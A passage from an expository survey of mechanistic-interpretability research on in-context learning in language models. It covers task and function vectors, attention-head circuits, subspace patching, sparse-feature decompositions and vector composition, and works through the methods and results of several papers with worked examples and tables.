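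Finally, they added the heads' summed outputs to zero-shot prompts, as one would a function vector. On classification, the task-recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level of ordinary ICL, and the task-learning heads improved it much less. The task-learning heads helped more when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that task vectors work mainly through task recognition. This probably holds for their classification tasks, but it can't fully explain Todd and colleagues' function vectors, because Todd and colleagues selected heads using shuffled-label prompts, which tends to exclude heads that supply only the kind of answer.

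Yang and colleagues' results for induction heads also differ from those of Yin and Steinhardt. The top induction heads ranked high for task recognition, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads, but Yin and Steinhardt actually found little overlap, although scores on the two measures were correlated. Two differences could explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues did not exclude heads that score high on both measures from removal, and in all of their main tasks the correct answer had usually appeared earlier in the prompt, so copying was more useful than it is for antonyms.

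### A circuit for arbitrary labels

None of these studies traces the information step by step from the demonstrations to the answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, do this for one narrow task, in which a prompt pairs short sentences with two arbitrary labels. Complaints might be followed by "bar" and compliments by "foo". They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 12 demonstrations. The steps are:

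1. About 20 heads in the middle layers move the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the label token after it. That position then holds both the class and the label.
2. At the last token, other heads write the class of the query. In Qwen, two heads do much of this work.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the class held at each label token and copy the labels where the two match.
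4. Heads in the last few layers, together with the final MLPs, turn the copied labels into a prediction.

The readers resemble induction heads that match the class of a sentence instead of an identical token.

The main evidence comes from changing one part of a prompt and patching in the result. For each position, an attention head computes a key, which determines how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is what the head takes from it. Gao and Gao patched the keys and values at the label tokens separately, for the eight readers that matched most sharply in Qwen. They measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other in nats, where a change of 0.7 doubles or halves the odds.

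| Change to the prompt | Effect of patching the values | Effect of patching the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | −2.16 nats | +0.56 nats |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | +0.10 nats | −0.55 nats |

The reader heads therefore use the class to decide where to attend and take the label from there. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin between the labels hardly changed (+0.08 nats), so the model's answer depends on the class rather than the particular sentence. The label token may still hold other information about the sentence, because this experiment detects only what affects the answer.

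In this circuit, the pairing of classes with labels stays spread over the label tokens, and the last token retrieves it in the upper layers. This doesn't fit the two-step account of Hendel and colleagues, in which one vector at the last token carries the task. The mismatch is unsurprising for arbitrary labels, because there is no familiar task for a single vector to identify. The query's class code only loosely resembles a function vector, though Gao and Gao describe them as the same kind of object. The code depends on the query, whereas a function vector is averaged over many queries.

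No single reader is essential. Removing any one of them in Qwen reduced performance by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao attribute this to how little one head can add to the final prediction by itself, at most 0.2 nats in their measurements. But when they removed 17 of the 20 readers, amplifying the other three restored only part of the lost performance, so the 17 must also carry information that the three lack.

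Another group of about two dozen heads pushes against the label that appeared most recently. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats on average, but left the model biased toward whichever label came last. A method that selects only heads that help the answer would miss this group.

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough. At the last token, they kept the outputs of 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the rest with outputs from similar prompts. The model favoured the correct label even more than usual, but did much worse when they kept a random set of the same size. The test left every other position intact, so it covers how the model reads the label tokens, not how it writes information to them. The 189 heads are a much larger share of the model's heads than Todd and colleagues used.

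The readers work well only after a label has repeated. With one demonstration per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two and 96% for six. Gao and Gao trace this to a signal at the last token that marks whether a label has repeated. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, the signal developed only if retrieving a label that had not repeated was a bad strategy. The last token can therefore carry information about whether the prompt contains a mapping, as distinct from which mapping it contains.

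When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the margin had two parts of similar size, one that followed the demonstrations and one that followed the meaning of the words. Gao and Gao separated them by swapping the words, which reverses only the second part. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, both parts grew with model size, but the part that followed the demonstrations grew faster. The same model therefore partly selects a known task and partly learns a new one on the same prompt.

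The account has limits. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how strongly readers attend to matching labels, and it failed on prompts with 18 demonstrations. In Llama, the repetition signal is weaker and the readers' output reaches the prediction by a different route. The circuit also works only for classes that the model already represents. For example, the model never learned to label words by their third letter, however many demonstrations it saw.

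### When separate tasks appear during training

A vector can select a task only if the model represents different tasks differently. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, watched these differences develop in a 12-layer transformer trained on four kinds of linear regression. Each kind used a different four of the 16 input numbers, so identifying the kind made the problem much easier.

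At first the model's activations for the four kinds overlapped, and it solved them all with one general method. Then one kind separated, and its error dropped sharply at the same point in training. The other three separated later, and their errors dropped when they did. Han and colleagues also patched in the average activation for the wrong kind. While three kinds still overlapped, swaps among them did little harm, but swaps between them and the separate one greatly increased the error. Once all four had separated, every swap greatly increased the error. The model had learned to represent the kinds separately at the same time as it learned to treat them differently.

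To look for this in language models, Han and colleagues defined a measure called task decodability. They collect 100 activations for each task from the token before the answer, and predict the task of each activation by a majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours. If $z$ is the true task, $\hat z$ the predicted one and $N$ the total number of activations, then

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = z_i]$$

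which is simply the share of correct predictions. The tasks were to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as a noun, or to apply an operation such as AND or XOR to two binary numbers. Han and colleagues kept the inputs similar across tasks so that the vote could not succeed just by recognizing them. They also included a task with random answers.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on tasks that were easier to decode. Decodability and ICL accuracy rose together across OLMo-7B's training checkpoints, more gradually than in the small transformer. Patching in an average activation for the right task raised accuracy by up to about 14% for tasks that separated well, such as AND, but by only about 2% for those that did not, such as XOR.

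However, the outputs in the demonstrations still differ between tasks. If the binary digits are random, AND and NOR produce a 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR and XNOR half the time. Random answers also produce a 1 half the time, and their activations overlapped with those for XOR and XNOR. A classifier given only the share of ones could sort the seven tasks into these three groups and then guess within each group, which would be right at most 43% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's average score with four demonstrations is also 43%. The match may be a coincidence, but a model could reach this score without identifying the operation.

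Han and colleagues then fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or left the weights unchanged and used a prompt designed to make the task easier to infer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Word type: decodability | Word type: accuracy | Binary: decodability | Binary: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
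| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They conclude that better task encoding causes better performance, and the gains from fine-tuning the early layers fit that. But fine-tuning the last layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 points without changing decodability, which they measured in earlier layers. The better prompt made word types almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only 9 points. Decodability measures only how well a model identifies a task, and the model evidently also needs to be able to carry it out.

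A transformer doesn't always need separate representations for different tasks. Han and colleagues trained one on several families of regression that a single method could solve, and it performed well on most of them even though its activations for the different families overlapped heavily.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found that a model can do ICL without forming a compact task vector. They trained small transformers from scratch on regression and whole-number arithmetic, then extracted a vector and inserted it into a prompt without examples. In a three-layer model trained on linear regression, the vector reduced the error from about 1.2, the level of random guessing, to 0.25, which was still somewhat worse than ordinary ICL. The vector worked only when outputs directly followed inputs in the prompt. When the researchers placed a token between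 them, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no task vector.

Deeper models spread the task over several layers. In eight-layer models, inserting a vector from any single layer was almost useless, although ICL worked well. The researchers could create a strong vector by adding a second training objective that required the model to answer a query from the inserted vector alone. This barely changed ordinary ICL on familiar tasks, but it made the models more robust to noisy demonstrations and to changes of task within a prompt. Transformers can therefore use a compact task vector for ICL, and doing so may be useful, but ordinary training does not always produce one. The models were tiny and their tasks artificial, so these results don't show how often large language models do ICL without such a vector.

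### Accurate answers without the right rule

These experiments all measure a model's answers, but a model can answer well without having the intended rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction* with 48 rules about attributes that could be low, medium or high. A rule might require two particular attributes to be high, with the other attributes irrelevant. They gave four instruction-tuned models (24 to 72 billion parameters) 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to rule out every alternative within the class of rules they considered. The models then either labelled new cases or stated the rule.

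They often labelled new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels of a relevant one. Telling a model which attributes and levels mattered helped considerably, but adding one unnecessary level to that information could undo much of the gain.

A model that states the rule wrongly might still use the correct rule internally without being able to put it into words. Liu and colleagues did not examine activations, and they found that training could improve the stated rules while preserving prediction accuracy. But because a model can predict accurately while stating the wrong rule, restored accuracy doesn't by itself show that a task vector carries the correct rule. If the model labels cases with an approximation that is usually right, a vector that reproduces its answers may carry only that approximation.

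## How many dimensions the task occupies

An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, but the model may use far fewer independent directions to distinguish an antonym task from a plural task. The other directions would then be free for other information, such as the words in the demonstrations. Researchers test this by patching an activation along some directions and leaving the rest unchanged.

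### Patching some directions of a vector

A subspace contains every vector that one can make by scaling and adding a fixed set of vectors. In ordinary space, a line through the origin is a subspace of one dimension and a plane through the origin is a subspace of two. The number of dimensions is the subspace's rank. To describe a subspace of rank $r$ in a residual stream with $d$ entries, choose $r$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. The projection onto the subspace is

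$$P = UU^\top$$

Multiplying an activation $h$ by $U^\top$ gives its $r$ coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those coordinates by $U$ gives $Ph$, a vector with $d$ entries. The remainder, $(I-P)h$, lies in the orthogonal complement, which has $d-r$ dimensions.

Subspace patching moves only the projected part from a clean run to a corrupted one:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupt}} + P(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}})$$

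Suppose the residual stream had three entries and the task lay along one direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Let the corrupted activation be $(1, 2, 3)$ and the clean one $(6, 2, 7)$. They differ by $(5, 0, 4)$, and the projection of this difference onto $u$ is $(0.6 \times 5)u = 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$. Adding this projection to the corrupted activation gives the patched activation, $(2.8, 4.4, 3)$. Its coordinate along $u$ is 5.2, the same as in the clean run, while everything perpendicular to $u$ still comes from the corrupted run. Patching the complement instead gives $(4.2, -0.4, 7)$, which keeps the corrupted coordinate of 2.2 along $u$ and takes the rest from the clean run.

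### A linear model of task subspaces

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a regression problem in which the tasks occupy a subspace by design. Each input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, each output is $y = w \cdot x$, and the weights $w$ define the task. Every task has the form $w = U\beta$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $\beta$ contains only $r$ numbers, so the output depends on the input only through the $r$ coordinates $z = U^\top x$.

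A learner that does not know $U$ has to estimate all $d$ weights. Tang and colleagues assume that it uses ridge regression, which fits the demonstrations while penalizing large weights, and they prove that its prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = z^\top \hat\beta + \Delta(x)$$

Here $z^\top\hat\beta$ is what ridge regression would predict from the relevant coordinates alone. The term $\Delta(x)$ is leakage, which arises when irrelevant coordinates happen to correlate with relevant ones in the demonstrations.

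For example, let each input be two numbers and the output equal the first of them. After a single demonstration, $(1, 1)$ with output 1, either number could account for the output. With a very small penalty, the learned weights are the smallest that fit, $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the prediction for the query $(2, 0)$ is 1. Regression on the first number alone would have given the correct answer, 2, so the leakage is −1. A second demonstration, $(1, -1)$ with output 1, removes the accidental correlation between the two numbers. The weights become $(1, 0)$ and the leakage disappears.

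If relevant and irrelevant inputs are independent in general, the bound on the error in $\hat\beta$ falls in proportion to $1/M$ for $M$ demonstrations and depends on $r$ instead of $d$. In this sense, a task from a small family is easier to learn. But the bound on the leakage also grows with the total variance of the irrelevant inputs, which usually rises with their number, so $d$ still matters indirectly. If the two kinds of input are correlated in general, part of the bound does not shrink as demonstrations are added.

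As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows how a transformer works, but it does suggest an experiment. If a language model does something similar, patching a small subspace should restore a task and patching the complement should not.

### Patching 73 of 4,096 directions

The main experiment uses 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of facts such as the capitals of countries. A clean prompt contains 12 demonstrations of one relation, and a corrupted prompt breaks their consistency, for instance by shuffling the labels. Tang and colleagues patched the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

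To find the subspace, they collected activations from clean prompts as the rows of a matrix $H$. For each prompt, the matching row of a second matrix $Y$ held the unembedding vector of the correct answer's first token. They then computed

$$C = \tfrac{1}{n} H^\top Y$$

and used a singular value decomposition to rank directions of activation space by how strongly they vary with the answer. They kept the smallest number that accounted for 98% of the total, which was 73 in the main run. The number stayed between 68 and 74 when prompts had 2 to 12 demonstrations, and fell from 69 to about 61 when the estimate used more data.

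They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and with a translation task. In that task, the clean prompt has English words with French translations, the other prompt has Spanish translations, and only French answers count as correct.

| Accuracy | Llama-3-8B, relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama-3-8B, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
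| No patch | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Clean prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Whole activation patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Complement patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |

In Llama-3-8B, the subspace recovered 20.5 of the 26 points between the corrupted and clean prompts, or 78.8%, and the complement recovered none. In Qwen, the subspace recovered 83.7%, and patching the complement made the model worse. On translation, the subspace recovered only 40.5%.

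The researchers also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. For an entity that occurs in both, such as a country with a capital and a language, they patched in the activation from a prompt for the other relation. Replacing the whole activation in Llama-3-8B redirected 76% of answers in one direction and 64% in the other, about as many as the model got right with real demonstrations of the target relation. Among subspaces of equal rank, patching the fitted one redirected 58.8% of answers, compared with 2.3% for a random one and 3.3% for one fitted to unrelated relations. Without a patch, 2.5% of answers already matched the target.

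The random subspace is a weak control. On average, 73 random directions out of 4,096 capture only 1.8% of the squared length of the difference between two activations, so the patch barely changes the activation. The subspace from unrelated relations is a better control because it comes from the same procedure as the subspace being tested.

The complement also carries some of the task signal, despite the 0% result. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how demonstrations change the activation for a query and added parts of that change to a zero-shot run. Adding the part inside the subspace gave 51% accuracy with one demonstration and about 66% with four or more. Adding the part in the complement gave 39% with one and 58% with 12. The full prompts reached 55% and 75%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the subspace is the main carrier of the task signal but not the only one, which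 is a fair reading of both experiments.

### The low rank that arithmetic guarantees

Low rank is less surprising than it looks. Suppose a researcher averages the activations for each of $K$ tasks, giving the means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, and subtracts their overall mean $\bar\mu$. The differences always add up to zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu) = 0$$

Each difference is therefore minus the sum of the others, so the $K$ differences span at most $K-1$ dimensions. For example, two points always lie on a line, and three in a plane. The means of 34 tasks would fit into 33 dimensions even if the model had assigned every task a random vector. A single task vector spans one dimension, whatever it contains.

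Patching partly answers this objection. The limit applies to averages, but Tang and colleagues patched activations from individual prompts, which also vary with the query and the demonstrations. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a small part of such an activation will restore the right answer. The subspace from unrelated relations failed to restore it, which shows that low rank alone is not enough. But this failure also suggests that different relations use different directions, in which case the rank would keep growing as researchers added relations. Tang and colleagues varied the number of examples and demonstrations, but not the number of relations, so their results don't show how fast the rank would grow.

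Their own subspace can exceed the limit because they fitted it to answer tokens, which are far more numerous than relations. With one target for each relation, the rank could not have exceeded 34. The additional directions must therefore help to distinguish answers within a relation, such as "Paris" from "Rome". The translation experiment has only two tasks, whose means differ along a single line, yet the same procedure selected 92 dimensions. Most of these probably distinguish one answer word from another.

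The patches may therefore transfer answers instead of tasks, which can happen whenever the clean and corrupted runs share a query. The swaps have the same weakness, because the inserted activation comes from a prompt about the same entity. None of the controls rules this out, because a random subspace, or one fitted to the answers of unrelated relations, would be as bad at transferring the answer "Paris" as at transferring the task.

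The pattern across layers also fits a representation of the answer better than a representation of the task. Patching the whole activation had almost no effect up to layer 14 and became much more effective after layer 21, about two thirds of the way through the model. Function vectors stopped working at about that depth in the models Todd and colleagues studied. When Tang and colleagues fitted a separate subspace at each layer, swapping whole activations began to work in the middle layers, but swapping only the subspace became as effective only in later layers. A subspace fitted to answers therefore leaves out much of the information in the activation at the layers where task vectors work best.

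The 73 directions probably hold the answers to these questions as well as whatever identifies the relation. The relation alone may occupy fewer. To separate the relation from the answers, researchers would have to patch the subspace between prompts with different queries, as they already do with task vectors and function vectors.

### Separate subspaces for meaning and spelling

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for low-dimensional structure without fitting directions to answers. They used two kinds of attention head in Llama-2-7b. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. What a head copies from a position depends on two of its weight matrices, $V$, which reads from the residual stream, and $O$, which writes to it. Feucht and colleagues summed the products for the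 80 strongest heads of each kind:

$$L = \sum_{\text{80 heads}} O V$$

Multiplying a word's activation by $L$ gives roughly what these heads would extract from it. They then tested whether relations between words become constant offsets, so that

$$L a - L b + L b' \approx L a'$$

With $a$ = Athens, $b$ = Greece and $b'$ = China, the nearest word to the result should be Beijing. The matrix from the concept heads raised accuracy from 47% with raw activations to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model's own ICL with five demonstrations. The matrix from the token heads worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding".

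Each head in this model can write to at most 128 dimensions, but the sum over 80 heads uses all 4,096. To find out how many were needed, Feucht and colleagues kept only the $r$ largest singular values of $L$ and set the others to zero. Accuracy on the tasks they tested held with $r$ as low as 256, one sixteenth of the space. Because $L$ is computed from the heads' weights, the number of relations does not limit its rank.

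This is evidence that a word's meaning and its spelling are partly separable within one activation. It is weaker evidence about tasks, because the experiment reads activations without changing them and so doesn't show that the model uses these offsets to answer questions. Feucht and colleagues also don't measure how much the two subspaces overlap, and both matrices worked for plural nouns. Antonyms failed, as expected, since no constant offset can represent them.

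### Task vectors as sums of a few features

A task vector can also be simple in the sense that it is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tested this mainly in Gemma-1 2B with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation from a few of them.

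Applying the autoencoder directly to a task vector worked poorly. It produced more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector was less effective than the original. A likely reason is that the autoencoder learned from individual activations, while a task vector is an average over many. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights $\theta$ of the features to suit the task. They added the rebuilt vector to zero-shot prompts, measured the model's loss on the correct answers, and minimized

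$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma-1 2B, and 50–80% across a wider set of models and autoencoders, with little loss of effect.

Many of the remaining features are active just before a model completes the task in ordinary text. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. One antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". When the researchers added single features to zero-shot prompts, most helped one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language.

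They also found task-detection features, which are active on tokens that complete a task, such as "cold". For each kind of feature, the table gives the share of total activation that falls on different tokens of an ICL prompt.

| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow before the answer | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output of a demonstration | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input of a demonstration | 3.2% | 3.2% |

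Removing the strongest detection feature for a task usually made the task's execution feature much less active, though the effect was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and forming a gerund. The evidence suggests that the model detects the relation at the outputs of the demonstrations and passes it to the arrow token, which fits the finding that FV heads attend mainly to those outputs.

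Because the method chooses features that reduce the loss, it could select features that can produce the right answers but that the model doesn't normally use. The features' activity in ordinary text and the removal experiments make this less likely. The computation as a whole is much less sparse than the vector. To retain 60% of the model's performance, on average, Kharlapenko and colleagues had to keep about 500 nodes in layers 10 to 17, where a node is one feature on one type of token. They needed only 10 to 60 nodes when they restricted the test to layers 11 and 12.

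Tasks that each use only a few features can still occupy many dimensions together. If each of 100 tasks used three features of its own, every task vector would be a sum of three directions, but the 300 directions could span 300 dimensions. The shared translation feature is more relevant to the total, because it shows that related tasks can reuse directions.

### Adding vectors to compose tasks

If tasks reuse directions systematically, adding and subtracting their vectors should produce vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted function vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item. They then combined these into a vector for naming the capital of the last item:

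$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

This would work exactly if each vector were the sum of one part for the position, $p$, one for the operation, $q$, and a constant $c$:

$$(p_{\text{first}} + q_{\text{capital}} + c) + (p_{\text{last}} + q_{\text{copy}} + c) - (p_{\text{first}} + q_{\text{copy}} + c) = p_{\text{last}} + q_{\text{capital}} + c$$

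The table compares the combined vector with ordinary ICL and with a function vector that Todd and colleagues extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task. Unlike their main results, these scores include queries that the model gets wrong with ICL.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: ICL | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: combined | Llama 2 70B: ICL | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: combined |
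|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capitalized first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
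| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

In GPT-J, the combined vector for capitals reached 60% accuracy, nearly twice that of ICL. For French it reached 6%, compared with 45% for ICL. But the comparison with ICL depends both on whether vectors add up and on whether any vector can induce the task. The extracted vector for French also did badly in both models, so addition is not the main problem there.

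The combined vectors do well compared with the extracted ones. In Llama 2 70B, they scored within 8 points of the extracted vector on every task. In GPT-J, they beat the extracted vectors on seven of the eight tasks, possibly because GPT-J handles the simpler tasks more reliably, which gives cleaner vectors for them. Results were less consistent in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the extracted vector for capitals scored 73% and the combined one only 37%.

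Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word from a list and transforming it may depend on complementary mechanisms. If so, the tasks would occupy fewer dimensions than their number allows. The eight operations in the table plus copying, each applied at two positions, give 18 tasks. If the tasks were unrelated, their centred vectors could span up to 17 dimensions. If each vector were the sum of a position part and an operation part, they would span at most nine, one for position and eight for operation. The composition results give some support for this kind of structure, but they compare only the vectors' effects, and different vectors can induce the same task.

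### Several tasks in one prompt

A prompt can also mix demonstrations of different tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. One set gave the sums of two numbers as numerals or as words in English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22% to the four correct answers. In every set, the models spread their probability over at least two tasks, though they often clearly favored some tasks in ways the demonstrations didn't explain.

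Models don't need mixed prompts in training to split probability between tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer to retrieve one character from a string of eight, and each training prompt used only one position. When they later gave it equal numbers of demonstrations for the second and sixth positions, it assigned about half the probability to each answer.

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from single-task prompts, and moved closer to a task's vectors as its share of the demonstrations increased. They plotted the vectors on two axes chosen to separate the tasks. With three tasks, this method always produces a flat picture, but it doesn't determine where the mixtures fall within it. The plot would also hide any differences between the mixtures and the single-task vectors outside those two axes.

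To test whether such intermediate vectors have the same effect as a mixed prompt, they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda) v_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The average reproduces only part of what a mixed prompt does. As $\lambda$ changed, probability shifted from one task's answer to the other's, but the shift followed $\lambda$ less closely, and the models gave more probability to irrelevant answers, than with real mixed prompts. For translation into German and Italian, the models gave irrelevant answers a large share of the probability, although the two correct translations were usually still the most likely single answers.

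Xiong and colleagues describe the model as performing several tasks at once. A more cautious reading is that the model assigns a probability to each task the prompt might specify, and the vector's position reflects those probabilities. It is hard to tell the two readings apart using the probabilities of a single token, since both require the model to compute more than one answer. After producing its first token, the model usually continues with only one task.

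## How much of the examples remains in the vector

Inducing a task in an empty prompt doesn't establish that a task vector is free of its examples, though researchers often describe it that way. Yang and colleagues, introducing their work on small transformers, give the usual view that the vector holds only task information and is "independent of the specific demonstration". This view is harder to test with function vectors because they are usually averages over many prompts, and averaging removes example contents whether or not the model does.

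### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Suppose the state at the last token of prompt $p$ is the sum of a part $t$ that is the same for every prompt of a task and a part $c_p$ that depends on the examples:

$$h_p = t + c_p$$

Suppose also that the content parts are independent of each other, average out to zero and have a typical length of $\sigma$. The mean over $N$ prompts is then

$$\bar h = t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} c_p$$

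and the second term has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The 100 prompts that Todd and colleagues averaged would shrink the content part to a tenth of its size and leave $t$ as it was.

Averaging over prompts can make the vector look much more stable. If the content part is three times as long as the task part and perpendicular to it, two individual states for the same task would have a cosine similarity of only $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two means, each over a different 100 prompts, would have a similarity of $1/(1+0.09) \approx 0.92$. Comparing only the means would suggest that the examples hardly matter, although they supply 90% of the squared length of each state.

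Real prompts are not fully independent, because they reuse examples. If 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each draw on a list of 200 countries, each country appears in about five prompts, and the mean keeps about 5% of the information a state held about that country. The content that a task's examples have in common is a bigger problem. The representations of different capitals don't average out to zero, since they are all capitals, and what they share ends up in $t$. So does anything to do with the separators or the number of demonstrations. An averaged vector therefore contains the rule, if the model represents one, along with everything else the prompts share.

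Hendel and colleagues found signs of such shared information by listing the words a task vector would favor if it were the model's final state. For naming capitals in GPT-J, the top 20 words included London, Paris, Berlin, Tokyo and Moscow. For gerunds they included "getting", "storing" and "working". These lists reflect the kind of output the task requires, but they don't show whether the vector retains its own demonstrations, because the model had already learned these words in training. In Pythia 12B the same method gave mostly single letters and words such as "the" and "in", so a word's absence from a list is weak evidence that the vector holds no information about it.

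Researchers can subtract some of the shared part. Todd and colleagues build function vectors from a head's raw average output on task prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead subtracts the head's expected output in a text corpus from its output on task prompts. This removes what the head would output in any text, but it can still leave in what the task prompts have in common, including their format and the kind of answer they call for.

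### Vectors from single prompts

Hendel and colleagues avoid the averaging problem because they take each vector from a single prompt. Using LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors for each task, with different demonstrations and a different dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. They also mapped the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same broad kind, such as translation, lay close together. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the examples and the dummy query have little influence on the vector.

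The distances don't support so much. In the sum above, two states for one task differ only in their contents, while two states for different tasks also differ in $t$. If the contents are independent of the tasks, the typical squared distances are

$$D^2_{\text{within}} = 2\sigma^2, \qquad D^2_{\text{between}} = 2\sigma^2 + \lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert^2$$

The typical distance between vectors from different tasks is larger than between vectors from the same task, however large $\sigma$ is. If $\sigma$ and $\lVert t_1 - t_2 \rVert$ were both 1, the typical distance would be 1.41 within a task and 1.73 between tasks, and the contents of the examples would account for two thirds of the squared distance between tasks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, distances within a task and distances between tasks can each vary so little that the two ranges hardly overlap, so t-SNE would still show clean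 clusters.

Vectors containing only the example words would also cluster by task, since each task has its own vocabulary. The clusters do show that a single state carries information that differs between tasks, which an average could not show. Testing whether the examples' contents play a minor part would require comparing the spread within tasks to the difference between tasks that use the same words, such as copying the first and the last letter of a list.

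Hendel and colleagues inserted one task's vector into a prompt that demonstrated another task. In one pair of tasks, the demonstrations copied the last letter of a list, and the vector came from prompts that copied the first. The model usually gave the first letter. This test also rules out the possibility that the vector holds no rule or examples, only a signal that makes later layers consult the demonstrations at earlier positions. Such a signal would have produced the last letter.

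The vector must therefore carry something specific to its task, which could be either a rule or a copy of the demonstrations it came from. Hendel and colleagues also suspect that the demonstrations left in the prompt lowered accuracy somewhat. If so, the later layers were still using them.

### Splitting one vector into its demonstrations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each demonstration contributes to a function vector. They studied six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on ten word-level tasks, with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations in a prompt. For a single prompt $p$, they summed the outputs of the FV heads at the last token, without averaging over prompts:

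$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

They then extracted a smaller vector for each demonstration. To get $v_i$, they blocked the last token's attention to every demonstration except the $i$-th, left its attention to the query in place, and again summed the outputs of the FV heads. Finally, they fitted the full vector as a weighted sum of these sub-vectors:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(p)$$

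The weights depend on a demonstration's position in the prompt but are the same for every prompt in a batch, so the fit can't adjust to individual prompts.

The contributions are roughly additive. In Gemma 2 2B, the model used for the main results, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

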